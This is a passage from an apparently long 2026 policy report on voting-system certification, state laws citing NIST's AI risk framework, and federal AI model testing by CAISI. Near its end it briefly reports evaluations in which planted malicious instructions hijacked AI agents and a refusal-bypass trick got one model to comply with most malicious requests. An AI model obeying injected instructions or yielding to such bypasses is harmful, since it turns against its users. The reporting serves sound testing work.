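| Hearing a vendor's appeal against decertification | Decertifying a system |
| Creating programs or changing policies | Running existing programs, including training and research |
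| Hiring an executive director or general counsel | Paying out grants on terms already set |

The VotingWorks application shows that the right-hand column works in practice, since no step needed a commissioner. Brooke Watters, the EAC's certification director, approved the test report for VxSuite 4.0 on August 27, seven weeks after the removals. Her letter listed the remaining steps. VotingWorks and the laboratory had to sign a statement, under penalty of law, that they had built the official software, deposited it and given election officials tools to identify it. Once the program director recommended certification, the agency's designated decision-maker had to grant it.

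The system won approval in mid-September (Stella 2026, *Despite Trump's efforts to kneecap it, a key federal election agency*). Hovland told Stella that most of the staff had stayed and that he and his colleagues had set up procedures for running the agency without a quorum. Waldman was right about the guidelines but too pessimistic about certification.

Ben Adida, who runs VotingWorks, said the company could now offer its system in "just about every state", up from a very small number. His remark supports the view that a federal certificate matters well beyond the dozen jurisdictions the EAC lists as requiring one, though he has a product to sell and many states still have to approve the system themselves.

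In early October the EAC still had no commissioners, and it continued to accept applications through November. The vacancy will cause more problems over time. Barbara Simons, a member of the EAC's Board of Advisors, said the guidelines are "frozen in time" while technology changes. The EAC also could not accredit a replacement if a laboratory closed.

### How a voting system loses its certificate

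HAVA makes the EAC responsible for decertification as well as certification, as the Congressional Research Service's *Voluntary Voting System Guidelines (VVSG)* sets out in its list of the agency's duties. The agency's program manual allows decertification on three grounds:

- the system doesn't meet the version of the guidelines that applies to it;
- someone has changed the system without following the program's rules;
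- the manufacturer has broken the rules in some other way that puts the system's quality or compliance in question.

EAC staff first inquire informally into whether a complaint is credible. If it is, they open a formal investigation. If the investigation finds a violation, the manufacturer receives a notice of noncompliance and has a chance to fix the problem and present its side. The agency decides whether to withdraw the certificate only after these steps, and the manufacturer can appeal.

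A presidential declaration can't replace this process, because it contains no finding about any particular machine. Certification to an older version isn't a ground for decertification either. A system that met version 1.0 when the EAC certified it still meets version 1.0 after the commissioners adopt a newer version, so the EAC could close version 1.0 to new systems in 2023 and leave existing certificates in place.

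The Center for American Progress' *Decertifying a Voting System Takes More Than a Presidential Declaration* (2026) likewise describes decertification as an "established, fact-driven process". One of its two authors, Ben Hovland, has a stake in the dispute because he is the commissioner fired in July. But anyone can check the argument against the public manual.

The manual gives less protection than a statute would, because the EAC wrote it and three commissioners could vote to change it. Until there are new commissioners, staff have to follow the current manual, but they can still decertify a system. A president who wanted to withdraw certificates might therefore pressure the executive director. But staff would have to investigate each system and find a violation, which would take time and leave a record that a court could examine.

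If staff did decertify a system, the vendor would have nobody at the EAC to hear its appeal because of the missing commissioners. The vendor would probably have to sue, and its customers might have to prepare for an election without knowing whether the certificate would be restored.

### What a withdrawn certificate would mean for states

A federal certificate has legal force only where state law gives it some. If the EAC withdrew the certificate for a widely used 1.0 system in June 2028, five months before a presidential election, the effect would depend on how each state's law is worded.

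| What state law requires | Machines already in use | New purchases |
|---|---|---|
| A current certificate before each election | Counties might have to stop using them | Blocked |
| A certificate for state approval or purchase | Probably still lawful | Blocked |
| A test by an accredited laboratory | Still lawful | Probably still allowed |
| No part of the federal program | Still lawful | Allowed, if the state approves |

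Nevada comes closest to the first row. Its county clerks must confirm before each federal election cycle that the EAC's program has certified their software. If a clerk had already confirmed this for 2028, the state would have to decide whether that was enough. If the state decided it wasn't, the county would have five months to get new machines, obtain an emergency exception or prepare for a hand count.

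Ohio is harder to classify. Its law requires a federal certification number for equipment that counties have acquired since December 2008, but another provision lets counties keep machines that meet the 2002 standards. The law would probably block a county from buying the decertified system, but a county that already owned it would have a good argument for keeping it.

Oregon can approve a voting system only if it has an EAC certificate or an accredited laboratory has examined it, so a system that lost its certificate could still meet the requirement through a laboratory examination. Arizona's law also depends on a laboratory's approval, and withdrawing a certificate wouldn't by itself invalidate a test the system had passed.

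Washington's statute requires that an "independent testing authority designated by" the EAC has tested and certified the device. That wording seems to refer to the laboratory, so a vendor could argue that the EAC's withdrawal made no difference. State officials might disagree.

The reason for the withdrawal would matter in every state. If the EAC had found that a scanner miscounted votes, officials in Oregon would want to stop using it even if the law let them continue. Officials would learn nothing new about the machines from a withdrawal based only on the age of the certificates.

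Rescinding every old certificate at once, as the order directed, would be much worse than withdrawing one, because counties in the strictest states would all need new equipment at the same time, with few or no products to choose from. The order provided no money to buy it.

### The case for central direction

The order attributes disputes over vote counts to an "American patchwork of voting methods" and contrasts this with Germany and Canada, where local officials count paper ballots in public. The comparison gives little support to section 4(b), which left machine counting in place and called for paper records that most of the country already had.

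The history of the guidelines is a better argument for presidential control. Vendors skipped version 1.1, and the EAC took nearly three years after adopting version 2.0 to deprecate version 1.0. A president can set a deadline faster than a commission that needs three votes from two parties. Voters can also hold a president responsible for the result, but few know who the EAC commissioners are.

But a deadline helps only if vendors can meet it, and presidential control could slow them down. Suppose one president bans barcodes in 2025 and the next allows them again in 2029. A vendor that needs three years to redesign and test a system would finish in 2028, a year before the rule changed back. Waiting would be safer, as vendors did when they expected version 2.0 to replace version 1.1.

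States would also have a reason to stop relying on the latest federal guidelines. New Mexico's law follows the most recent version, so each president's changes could limit which machines its officials may approve. A state that didn't want this could cite a fixed version or write its own standards, as California did. The guidelines might then apply in fewer places, even with more political force behind them.

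Verified Voting opposed the order even though it has long campaigned for paper records, saying the order intruded on the states' role and created "unnecessary uncertainty for election officials". Clear Ballot, a vendor whose ballots don't use barcodes, announced that it was "in full compliance" with the order. But its recent certificates are to version 1.0, and the order directed the EAC to rescind those certificates.

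The argument for central direction is a stronger argument for legislation than for presidential control. The Constitution lets Congress override state rules for congressional elections. Congress did so in HAVA, which set a deadline of January 2006 for its mandatory requirements and paid states to replace old machines. It could set a deadline for retiring version 1.0 in the same way. But Congress has been reluctant to go further, and hasn't passed any of the repeated proposals to require paper records that voters can check.

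## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework in state law and federal purchasing

Congress asked for NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST released version 1.0 on January 26, 2023, after several public drafts and workshops, according to its web page *AI Risk Management Framework*. NIST can revise the framework without a vote, whereas the EAC needs three commissioners' votes to change the voting guidelines. No federal program tests products against the AI RMF.

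That week AIwire (2023) interviewed Andrew Burt, a lawyer who considered the framework's voluntary status an advantage and predicted that it would "set the standard". State legislators began citing the framework in laws the next year. But Colorado repealed the most demanding of those laws before it took effect, and the remaining ones require much less.

### What the framework asks of an organization

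The framework has four functions, called govern, map, measure and manage. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides them into categories and then into 72 subcategories, each a short description of something an organization should have in place. Suppose a hospital group gets 20,000 job applications a year and buys software that ranks them, so that its recruiters read only the top half. (The numbers in this example are invented.)

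Govern covers the organization as a whole. The hospital group adds the software to an inventory of its AI systems, makes an executive responsible for it, and plans what recruiters will do if the software fails. It also decides how much risk it will accept, in this case that the software may put no more than 10 percent of qualified applicants in the bottom half, whatever their background.

Map covers the setting in which the group will use the software. Staff write down its purpose, the people it affects, its known limits and how recruiters will oversee it. They learn that the vendor developed it mainly for office jobs, so it may misjudge nurses who took time off to raise children. After this stage, the group should know enough to decide whether to use the software.

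The Measure function covers testing. Staff run the software on 2,000 old applications that recruiters have already judged. The software puts 8 percent of all qualified applicants in the bottom half, but 22 percent of qualified applicants who had taken a career break. Staff also record what they can't measure, such as how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

Manage covers what the group does about the results. The group could drop the software or ask the vendor to fix it. Instead, it decides that recruiters will read every application that shows a career break and that staff will repeat the test every six months.

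### Why an auditor can't pass or fail a product

Laboratories test voting equipment against fixed limits. Under the 2002 standards, for example, a laboratory could accept one error in 500,000 ballot positions, and the limit was the same for every vendor. The AI RMF has no such numbers. Under the framework, an organization should evaluate its system for fairness and document the results. For safety, it should show that the remaining risk is within its own tolerance. Two hospital groups with different limits could therefore use the same software, unchanged, and follow the framework equally well.

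Organizations also choose which parts to apply. NIST writes that the framework's actions "do not constitute a checklist" and that some users may select only certain categories. A company that achieved ten of the 72 outcomes could truthfully say it used the framework.

Most of the outcomes also describe an organization, not a product. The vendor in the example can't sell software that "meets the AI RMF", because much of the risk depends on how the hospital group uses the rankings.

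An auditor could still usefully check that the inventory exists, that staff ran the tests and that recruiters read the applications they were supposed to read. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, suits this kind of audit better because it sets requirements against which outside auditors can certify an organization. Certification shows that a company has a working process, but not how often its software is wrong.

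NIST had a good reason to leave numerical limits out of the AI RMF. Voting machines all do much the same job, while AI systems read X-rays, flag fraud and answer customers' questions, and no single error rate would suit them all. But the lack of limits makes the framework harder to put into law. Ohio can require a voting machine to have a federal certification number, but a legislature that wants to use the AI RMF has to use looser terms, such as "reasonable" or "substantially complies", and leave a court or an attorney general to decide what they mean.

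### Colorado's duty, repealed before it began

Colorado's AI Act (Colorado General Assembly, *Senate Bill 24-205*, 2024) applied to AI systems that make, or play a substantial part in, important decisions about people, including those on jobs, loans, housing and health care. It required businesses that use such systems to take reasonable care to protect people from discrimination by the systems, and to run a risk management program.

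The act required a business to have a program that was reasonable in light of the "latest version" of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework at least as strict as the act. What counted as reasonable also depended on the business's size, the kind of system and the sensitivity of the data. The reference to the standard was a rolling one, so it applied to each new version.

The act also gave businesses some legal protection. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, says that they could demonstrate reasonable care through a program consistent with the AI RMF. But under the bill's text, if the attorney general sued, the court would presume that a business had taken reasonable care only if it had met all of its duties under the relevant section, including the program.

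None of this took effect. The legislature first set the act to start on February 1, 2026, then delayed it to June 30. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop the act, and the federal government joined the suit. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27. On May 14, before the court reached a final decision, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement.

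The new law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), mainly requires disclosure. A business must notify people when it uses automated technology in an important decision. If the decision goes against someone, the business has 30 days to explain the technology's role. The person can also ask for a human review, which the business must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". None of these duties refers to a risk framework. The legislature also dropped the duty of care, the risk management program and the affirmative defenses, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*.

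The law is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, unless xAI's challenge delays it (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026)). The attorney general must issue detailed rules by that date (Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*).

Federal pressure probably helped end the 2024 act, but it can't be the whole explanation. In October 2025, two months before the president's order against state AI laws, Polis set up a working group to find an alternative, and the legislature adopted the group's proposal almost word for word. The number of businesses involved probably mattered too. A state that requires certified voting machines puts most of the cost on a handful of vendors, whereas Colorado's act would have applied to employers, lenders and landlords across the state.

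### Ohio's safe harbor for cybersecurity

A legislature can also use a standard without requiring anyone to follow it. Under a safe harbor, a business that follows a named standard gets a legal defense or a presumption that it took proper care. Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 is an early and influential example.

The Ohio act gives a business a defense against claims that its poor security caused a theft of personal data, if it had a written security program that reasonably conformed to a recognized framework. The act's list of frameworks includes NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, first published in 2014. Like the AI RMF, it groups outcomes under a few broad functions. NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists the six in version 2.0: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover.

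Suppose thieves steal 50,000 customer records from an online shop in Columbus, and customers sue the shop for negligence. If the shop shows that it had a suitable security program and followed it, it can win even if better database security would have stopped the thieves. A shop without a program hasn't broken the Ohio act, but it has to defend itself in the ordinary way. The legislature wrote that it wanted to encourage better security through voluntary action and wasn't setting a minimum standard.

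The act also handles new versions sensibly. When NIST or another body revises a listed framework, a business that relies on it has one year to conform. NIST published version 2.0 of the Cybersecurity Framework in February 2024, so businesses had until February 2025. Kentucky's 36-month grace period for new voting guidelines was too short because the state had to wait for vendors and laboratories, whereas an Ohio business can update its program itself.

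There is little evidence that the act changed what businesses do. They don't register their programs with the state, and the defense comes up only after a theft and a lawsuit, which may settle or end for other reasons. Some of the businesses the act protects were surely following a framework already. Utah, Connecticut and Iowa later passed similar laws, which shows that the idea appeals to legislators but isn't evidence of its effect on security.

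By a rough calculation, the effect on its own may be small. Suppose a company has a 2 percent chance each year of a lawsuit that would cost it $1 million, and the defense raises its chance of winning by 30 percentage points. The defense is then worth about $6,000 a year. If a proper program costs $50,000 a year, the company won't start one just for the legal protection, though the protection might persuade a company that was already close to starting one.

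### Texas's narrower version

Texas borrowed the safe harbor idea for its AI law, which Governor Greg Abbott signed on June 22, 2025, and which took effect on January 1, 2026. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, counts Texas as the fourth state with an AI law that applies across industries.

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* bans a short list of AI uses. For example, nobody may develop or deploy an AI system that intentionally encourages suicide or crime, or use one with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. Unequal results alone don't prove that intent. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, and he must first give the company 60 days to fix the problem. Penalties range from $10,000 for a violation the company could have fixed to $200,000 for one it couldn't, plus daily fines if a violation continues.

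A company can escape liability if it discovers the violation itself in one of four ways:

- feedback from someone who believes there is a violation;
- testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave;
- following guidelines from state agencies;
- an internal review, if the company "substantially complies" with the most recent version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized risk framework.

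NIST published the profile in July 2024 as a supplement to the AI RMF, so Texas's rolling reference is to a related document rather than the main framework.

Suppose a manager at a staffing company in Dallas sets its software to reject every applicant over 50. If an internal review uncovers this, the company needs to show that it was following the profile or a similar framework to be protected. If an applicant's complaint or a routine test reveals it, the company gets the same protection without having followed any framework.

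This gives companies only a weak reason to use the AI RMF. The framework matters for one of the four routes, and the law already presumes that every defendant took reasonable care. Most of the bans also require intent, so a company that discriminates by accident faces little risk under this law. The profile isn't a natural fit for the staffing company, because NIST wrote it for systems that generate text, images and other content, and the company's software only sorts applications. The company would do better to rely on the main AI RMF as "another" recognized framework.

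### California and Montana

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to companies that build the most powerful AI models. The largest must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and explain in it how they incorporate national and international standards and industry best practices. That requirement doesn't name the AI RMF or say how many standards a company must use. It is a disclosure rule, and its reference to standards is open-ended, neither fixed nor rolling.

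But the law also requires each of these companies to follow its own published plan, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. If a company's plan says it tests every new model according to a particular NIST document, the company must then follow that document. A cautious lawyer would therefore advise the company to promise less. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, was amended to be closer to California's law and now takes a similar approach.

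Montana's Right to Compute Act of 2025 is closer to what Colorado repealed. It applies when an AI system controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, such as a power plant. The operator must write a reasonable risk management policy, taking into account the latest version of the AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework. This duty is light because an operator could consider the AI RMF and then reject much of it.

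| Law | Standard cited | What the law creates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ohio, 2018 | Listed cybersecurity frameworks, with a year to adopt revisions (rolling) | Safe harbor | In force |
| Colorado, 2024 | AI RMF or an alternative (rolling) | Duty to run a risk program, plus legal protection | Repealed before taking effect |
| Montana, 2025 | AI RMF or an alternative (rolling) | Duty to consider a framework | In force |
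| Texas, 2025 | Generative AI Profile or an alternative (rolling) | Safe harbor for some violations | In force |
| California, 2025 | No particular standard | Disclosure, and a duty to follow one's own plan | In force |
| Colorado, 2026 | None in its main duties | Disclosure and human review | Due to start in January 2027 |

None of these laws requires a company to use a NIST document. Those that name the AI RMF or its profile also accept ISO/IEC 42001 or another recognized framework. That makes a rolling reference less risky than it is for voting machines. New Mexico's officials may have no lawful way to buy a voting system if the newest federal guidelines are unworkable, whereas a Montana power company that dislikes NIST's next version can use the ISO standard. Because companies have these alternatives, even perfect compliance with the law wouldn't show that anyone had adopted the AI RMF.

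### The president's edits

A state that uses a rolling reference also accepts whatever the federal government later puts in the document. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from the AI RMF. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now explains this on its opening page.

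One category under the govern function is clearly affected, because it asks organizations to prioritize workforce "diversity, equity, inclusion, and accessibility". NIST might also remove a subcategory on the environmental effects of training AI models, though it doesn't mention climate change by name. NIST could leave the subcategory on fairness and bias alone, since it uses none of the listed terms.

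Colorado's 2024 anti-discrimination act used the latest version of the AI RMF as one of its standards for judging businesses. If the act had survived, the president's edits to the framework would have changed that standard without a vote by Colorado's legislature. Businesses would still have had to protect people from discrimination, because the act itself required it, but they might have had less federal guidance on how to do it.

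In March 2025 the president tried to change the voting guidelines too, but a court ruled that he couldn't direct the EAC in that way. The AI RMF has no comparable protection, because NIST is part of the Commerce Department and the president can give it instructions through the ordinary chain of command.

In August 2026, thirteen months after the plan, NIST was still offering version 1.0 and describing the revision as in progress. So a federal agency can be slow to update a voluntary document even when it needs no quorum and has orders from the president.

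NIST may also rename the framework or the profile. A presidential order of September 29, 2026, introduced the term "super intelligence", and NIST is rewriting its communications to use it. Its AI program is now the "SI Program". If the document titles changed to match, Texas's law would cite an outdated title, much as some state voting laws still cite standards from the FEC. The practical effect would be small, since the renamed document would presumably still count as a recognized framework.

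### Federal purchasing

The federal government can also promote a standard as a customer. The Cybersecurity Framework is a precedent. NIST wrote it as voluntary guidance for companies that run critical infrastructure. In May 2017, without an act of Congress, the president ordered every federal agency to use the framework to manage its own risks.

The AI RMF hasn't been treated the same way. In March 2024, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) encouraged agencies to draw on it in memorandum M-24-10. In April 2025, OMB replaced that memorandum with M-25-21, on how agencies use AI, and replaced separate October 2024 guidance on how they buy it with M-25-22.

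For uses of AI that could seriously affect people's rights or safety, M-25-21 requires agencies to test the system in advance, assess its likely impact, monitor it and keep people in charge of it. These requirements cover much of what the AI RMF recommends, but they come from OMB's own list, and agencies can waive parts of it. Neither memorandum made conformity with the AI RMF a general condition for selling to the government.

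OMB can bind AI vendors through federal contracts. In December 2025, to carry out a presidential order from July of that year, it told agencies that their contracts for large language models (the systems behind chatbots) must require the models to be truthful and ideologically neutral. The administration chose different conditions from those in NIST's framework.

Purchasing requirements could have more effect than any of the state laws in the table. They also most closely resemble how voting guidelines work, since states mostly apply the guidelines when a county buys new machines. An agency would still need something more definite than the AI RMF to put in a contract, such as a requirement for an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a particular set of test results.

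### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

HAVA left states free to require the voting guidelines, and most did. The administration, however, has spent the past year trying to limit states' power to pass binding AI rules.

The federal effort to limit state AI laws began with an executive order on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order created a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. It also cut off part of a federal broadband program's money for states with "onerous" AI laws. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a proposed policy statement under which federal rules would override laws like Colorado's wherever the two conflict.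 By then Colorado had replaced its law.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, has opposed each step, arguing that neither a president nor the commission can cancel a state law. A similar argument succeeded against the president's order on voting machines, but a court could decide the AI question differently because it would have to consider different federal powers and statutes.

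Congress has a much better claim to override state AI laws, but by late November 2026 it hadn't passed a law to do so. A bipartisan House proposal would have blocked state AI laws for three years (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). The leading bill is now the FRONTIER Act, from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. It would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

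That wording would affect laws like California's most, though the word "new" makes it debatable whether laws already in force are covered. It would have less effect on the laws that cite the AI RMF, because the bill protects state rules for businesses that use AI, the group Montana's act covers, and the states' own purchasing. A state could therefore still require its AI suppliers to follow a named standard, as states do with voting machines.

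The bill may change substantially before a vote. Democrats take control of the House in January 2027, and on November 19 Trahan called for a federal minimum that would leave stricter state laws in place. If Congress agreed, states could keep adding requirements, but someone would have to decide which laws were stricter. That would be hard for a law built around the AI RMF. A limit of one error in a million is clearly stricter than one in a thousand, but it is much less clear whether a duty to "consider" a framework is stricter than a duty to publish a report.

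Federal pressure can affect states even without a statute. When Abbott signed Texas's law, Congress was considering a ban on state AI rules. In a statement printed with the Texas Legislature's text, he wrote that if federal law prohibited state enforcement, he would tell agencies to make sure Texas didn't lose federal money. A state ready to give up its AI law to protect its budget may not put much effort into building a program to enforce it.

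### How many organizations use the framework

NIST doesn't register organizations that use the AI RMF or certify that they follow it. It publishes examples of how some organizations have used it, but these don't show how many have done so. The AI RMF has no equivalent of the EAC's list of certificates, which lets anyone check which voting systems have met which version of the guidelines.

That leaves surveys, which measure what people claim. If a survey asks managers whether their organization uses the NIST AI RMF, some who say yes may have worked through all 72 outcomes, while others may have copied only the idea of an inventory. Both answers would be honest, because NIST lets users pick the parts they want. The result would also depend heavily on who answered. Members of an AI governance association are far more likely to have read the framework than owners of small businesses that use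 AI to sort job applications.

Researchers would get more useful survey results by asking about specific actions, such as whether the organization has an inventory of its AI systems and when it last tested one for bias, and then asking to see the documents. Even then, they couldn't show that the organization acted because of the AI RMF, since many companies would keep an inventory anyway for security or accounting.

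The Cybersecurity Framework has had the same problem for much longer. NIST publicized an estimate from the research firm Gartner that 30 percent of US organizations used it in 2015, and a forecast that 50 percent would by 2020. Those figures don't measure how much of the framework each organization applied. In 2020, six years after NIST published the framework, GAO reported that most of the nine federal agencies responsible for protecting critical infrastructure had no way to determine how widely their industries had adopted it. The 12 organizations that GAO interviewed all said they used at least part of it, but they were a selected group and can't represent the whole economy.

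### The AI RMF on the four measures of adoption

| Measure | Result in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Named in law | Yes, in Montana, and in Texas through the Generative AI Profile |
| Required by law | Barely: Montana's operators must consider it or an alternative |
| Met by a product on sale | Can't be determined, because the framework has no pass mark for products |
| Met by products in actual use | Unknown |

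The first row covers only the state AI laws discussed here, so the true number may be higher. It is still small compared with the number for the voting guidelines. In 2001, eleven years after the FEC published its standards, GAO counted 38 jurisdictions that required them at least in part. The AI RMF is less than four years old, and legislators are still arguing about whether to regulate AI at all, so more states may well cite it.

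Time alone won't fix the last two rows. The EAC needed more than four years to certify the first version 2.0 voting system, but everyone already knew what a certificate would mean. Before a product could be certified under the AI RMF, someone would have to write requirements for that kind of product, with tests that it could fail. NIST has begun to write profiles for narrower uses, and in April 2026 it released a concept note for one on critical infrastructure. The note describes the profile as a guide to risk management practices, so an operator could follow all of it and still have no test result to show a buyer.

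## Federal evaluation guidance and voluntary testing of AI models

NIST's risk framework describes how an organization should manage its AI systems, but it doesn't provide a test for models. CAISI, a center inside NIST, does test models. Five large American developers have agreed to let it test theirs before release, although no law requires this. The tests have no pass mark, and CAISI has published few of the results.

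### From safety institute to standards center

The Commerce Department created the U.S. AI Safety Institute inside NIST in November 2023. According to NIST's *Guidelines* (2024), the institute's work included publishing guidelines on reducing the risks of advanced AI models. One set, on preventing deliberate misuse, reached a second draft in January 2025.

In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the AI Safety Institute as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the name. The center became industry's main point of contact in the government for testing, joint research and best practices. After the September 2026 order on "super intelligence", it changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), but its agreements and most of its guidance still carry the name CAISI.

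Unlike the EAC, neither the institute nor the center was created by an act of Congress. One commerce secretary created the institute and another reorganized it into CAISI, so a later secretary could change it again without Congress's approval.

The center is also small. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. That would cover testing of about ten new voting systems at the price vendors pay. In April 2026 the center's director lost the job within days of being hired, and the next director resigned after a few months. NIST's head has been acting director since then.

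### The testing agreements

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024. On May 5, 2026, NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. CAISI had renegotiated the first two to fit the new administration's priorities.

Under the agreements, the government can evaluate models before and after their public release. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of still-unreleased models. That is about two a month if the count starts with the first agreements.

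NIST wrote that developers "frequently" give CAISI versions of a model with the safeguards reduced or removed, which implies that they don't always do so. A model on sale might refuse to help break into a power company's network, and while it refuses, testers can't measure how much it could help someone who got around the refusal.

The testing has led to at least one repair. In 2025 CAISI's testers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer. An attacker could have combined them to take over a user's session. OpenAI fixed them within one business day of the report.

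Meta, another large American developer, isn't among the five companies in these announcements. Its absence doesn't show that it refused, since it may have tested with the government in some other way. CAISI doesn't publish which developers declined testing or which tests developers limited.

### Secret criteria and a new role for the White House

On June 2, 2026, the president signed an order on AI and cybersecurity, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It created a second kind of voluntary testing, which CAISI doesn't run. The National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, uses classified tests to decide which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. NIST's director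 has only a consulting role. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing of AI models.

The White House finished the framework for this testing on August 3, two months after the order, but didn't disclose the document, the metrics or a start date (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It still hadn't released the framework as of September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

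Keeping the test questions secret makes sense because developers could train a model on published questions, and questions about hacking could help attackers. NIST keeps the data secret in a separate program, launched in July 2026, that grades models on material they haven't seen. But an agency can publish its criteria without publishing the questions. Secret criteria can't spread the way the voting guidelines did, because a state can't write criteria into law if its legislators aren't allowed to read them.

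Three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site The Information. They would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

The Associated Press also reported that the center had stopped publishing its research, and that Congress began asking why in August. "Stopped" is too strong, because NIST's news list includes an evaluation of GLM-5.3, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released on August 14, and guidance issued in November.

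The list does suggest a narrower problem. The 2026 evaluations it identifies by model are of DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, all Chinese models that anyone can download. CAISI can test these and publish its findings without permission. In 2024, by contrast, the AI Safety Institute and its British counterpart published joint evaluations of unreleased models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

### What testers do under the guidance

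NIST has pointed out that many AI evaluations don't state precisely what they measured. CAISI's main attempt to fix this is a draft called NIST AI 800-2, which NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced on January 30, 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a computer can score. The draft is voluntary and is meant for technical staff at companies that build, use or test AI models.

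The draft's practices follow the order of an evaluation. Suppose a bank wants to know whether an AI agent can handle refund requests.

1. **Set the objective.** The bank decides what it wants to learn, such as how often the agent pays the right amount, or how bad its worst mistakes are.
2. **Choose a benchmark.** Staff look for a set of tasks that measures this. A test of general knowledge would be no use.
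3. **Design the test.** They settle matters such as the wording of the instructions and how many times the agent tries each task. They have to balance cost against realism and against the need to compare models fairly.
4. **Run and debug it.** They track the results over time and look for faults in the test itself. If the answer key has the wrong refund for one customer, the agent will lose points for being right.
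5. **Analyze the results.** They calculate how uncertain the score is.
6. **Report them.** They share the details of the test and consider giving the result for each task as well as the total. They may also release transcripts of what the agent did.
7. **Limit the claims.** If they tested only refunds, they don't claim that the agent can approve loans.

An outsider could check some of this from the bank's report, such as whether it gives a margin of error and the number of attempts at each task. Other parts are too loosely worded to check. For example, the draft recommends that testers "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", so a tester who considered doing so and decided against it would still have followed the draft.

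The draft also lets testers choose the number of attempts, as a trade-off between cost and certainty. Researchers at Princeton University argued instead in *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) that repeated runs should be a basic requirement, because a single score can hide how reliable an agent is.

Suppose two agents each get 70 of 100 refund tasks right. The first always succeeds at the same 70 and fails at the other 30, while the second has a 70 percent chance of success at every task. If the bank runs the test five times, the first agent will get 70 tasks right in all five runs, but the second will get only about 17 right in all five. The bank could use the first agent and send staff the 30 kinds of request it gets wrong. It couldn't do this with the second, because it couldn't tell in advance which requests would go wrong.

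The Princeton group had tested 14 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic in more than 500 benchmark runs. Among models released between early 2024 and late 2025, accuracy had risen steadily but reliability had barely improved. The group called its findings preliminary, and was recommending its own measurement method. But the example, which doesn't depend on those findings, shows that two testers could follow the draft and reach quite different conclusions about the same agent.

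The same comment pointed out that aircraft systems must meet set reliability targets before they enter service. The draft sets no such targets for AI models. Its practices could make test reports more honest, but a report can follow all of them even if the model fails most of its tasks.

CAISI and NIST have since released more drafts. NIST AI 200-2, from August 2026, describes how an organization can build a set of tests around its own objectives instead of using one fixed test for everyone (ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026)). The newest draft, announced in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about measuring uplift, or how much more a person can do with an AI model than without it. It is open for comment until February 22, 2027.

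### What a published evaluation looks like

In 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. In one test, evaluators planted malicious instructions in the material an AI agent was working with, to see whether the agent would follow them instead of the user's. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to do so as agents using the leading American models. When evaluators used a common trick for getting around refusals, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

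A company choosing between these models could use such figures. But CAISI compared the models with each other and not against a required limit, so 8 percent was a better result but didn't show that a model had met a standard. The center wasn't a neutral judge between American and Chinese products, because its duties include assessing America's position in international AI competition, but the gaps are large enough that this is unlikely to explain the whole result.

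A pass mark would also raise statistical problems. NIST AI 800-3, a report on analyzing benchmark scores, uses results from 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks. The report used a statistical method that estimates how hard each question is, and found that it measured the uncertainty in a score more efficiently than simpler methods.

The uncertainty can be large. Suppose the pass mark is 80 percent and a model answers 82 percent of 200 questions correctly. A simple calculation gives a margin of error of about 5 points, so the model's true rate on such questions could easily be below 80 percent. The tester would need more questions or a rule for close results.

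### Who uses the guidance

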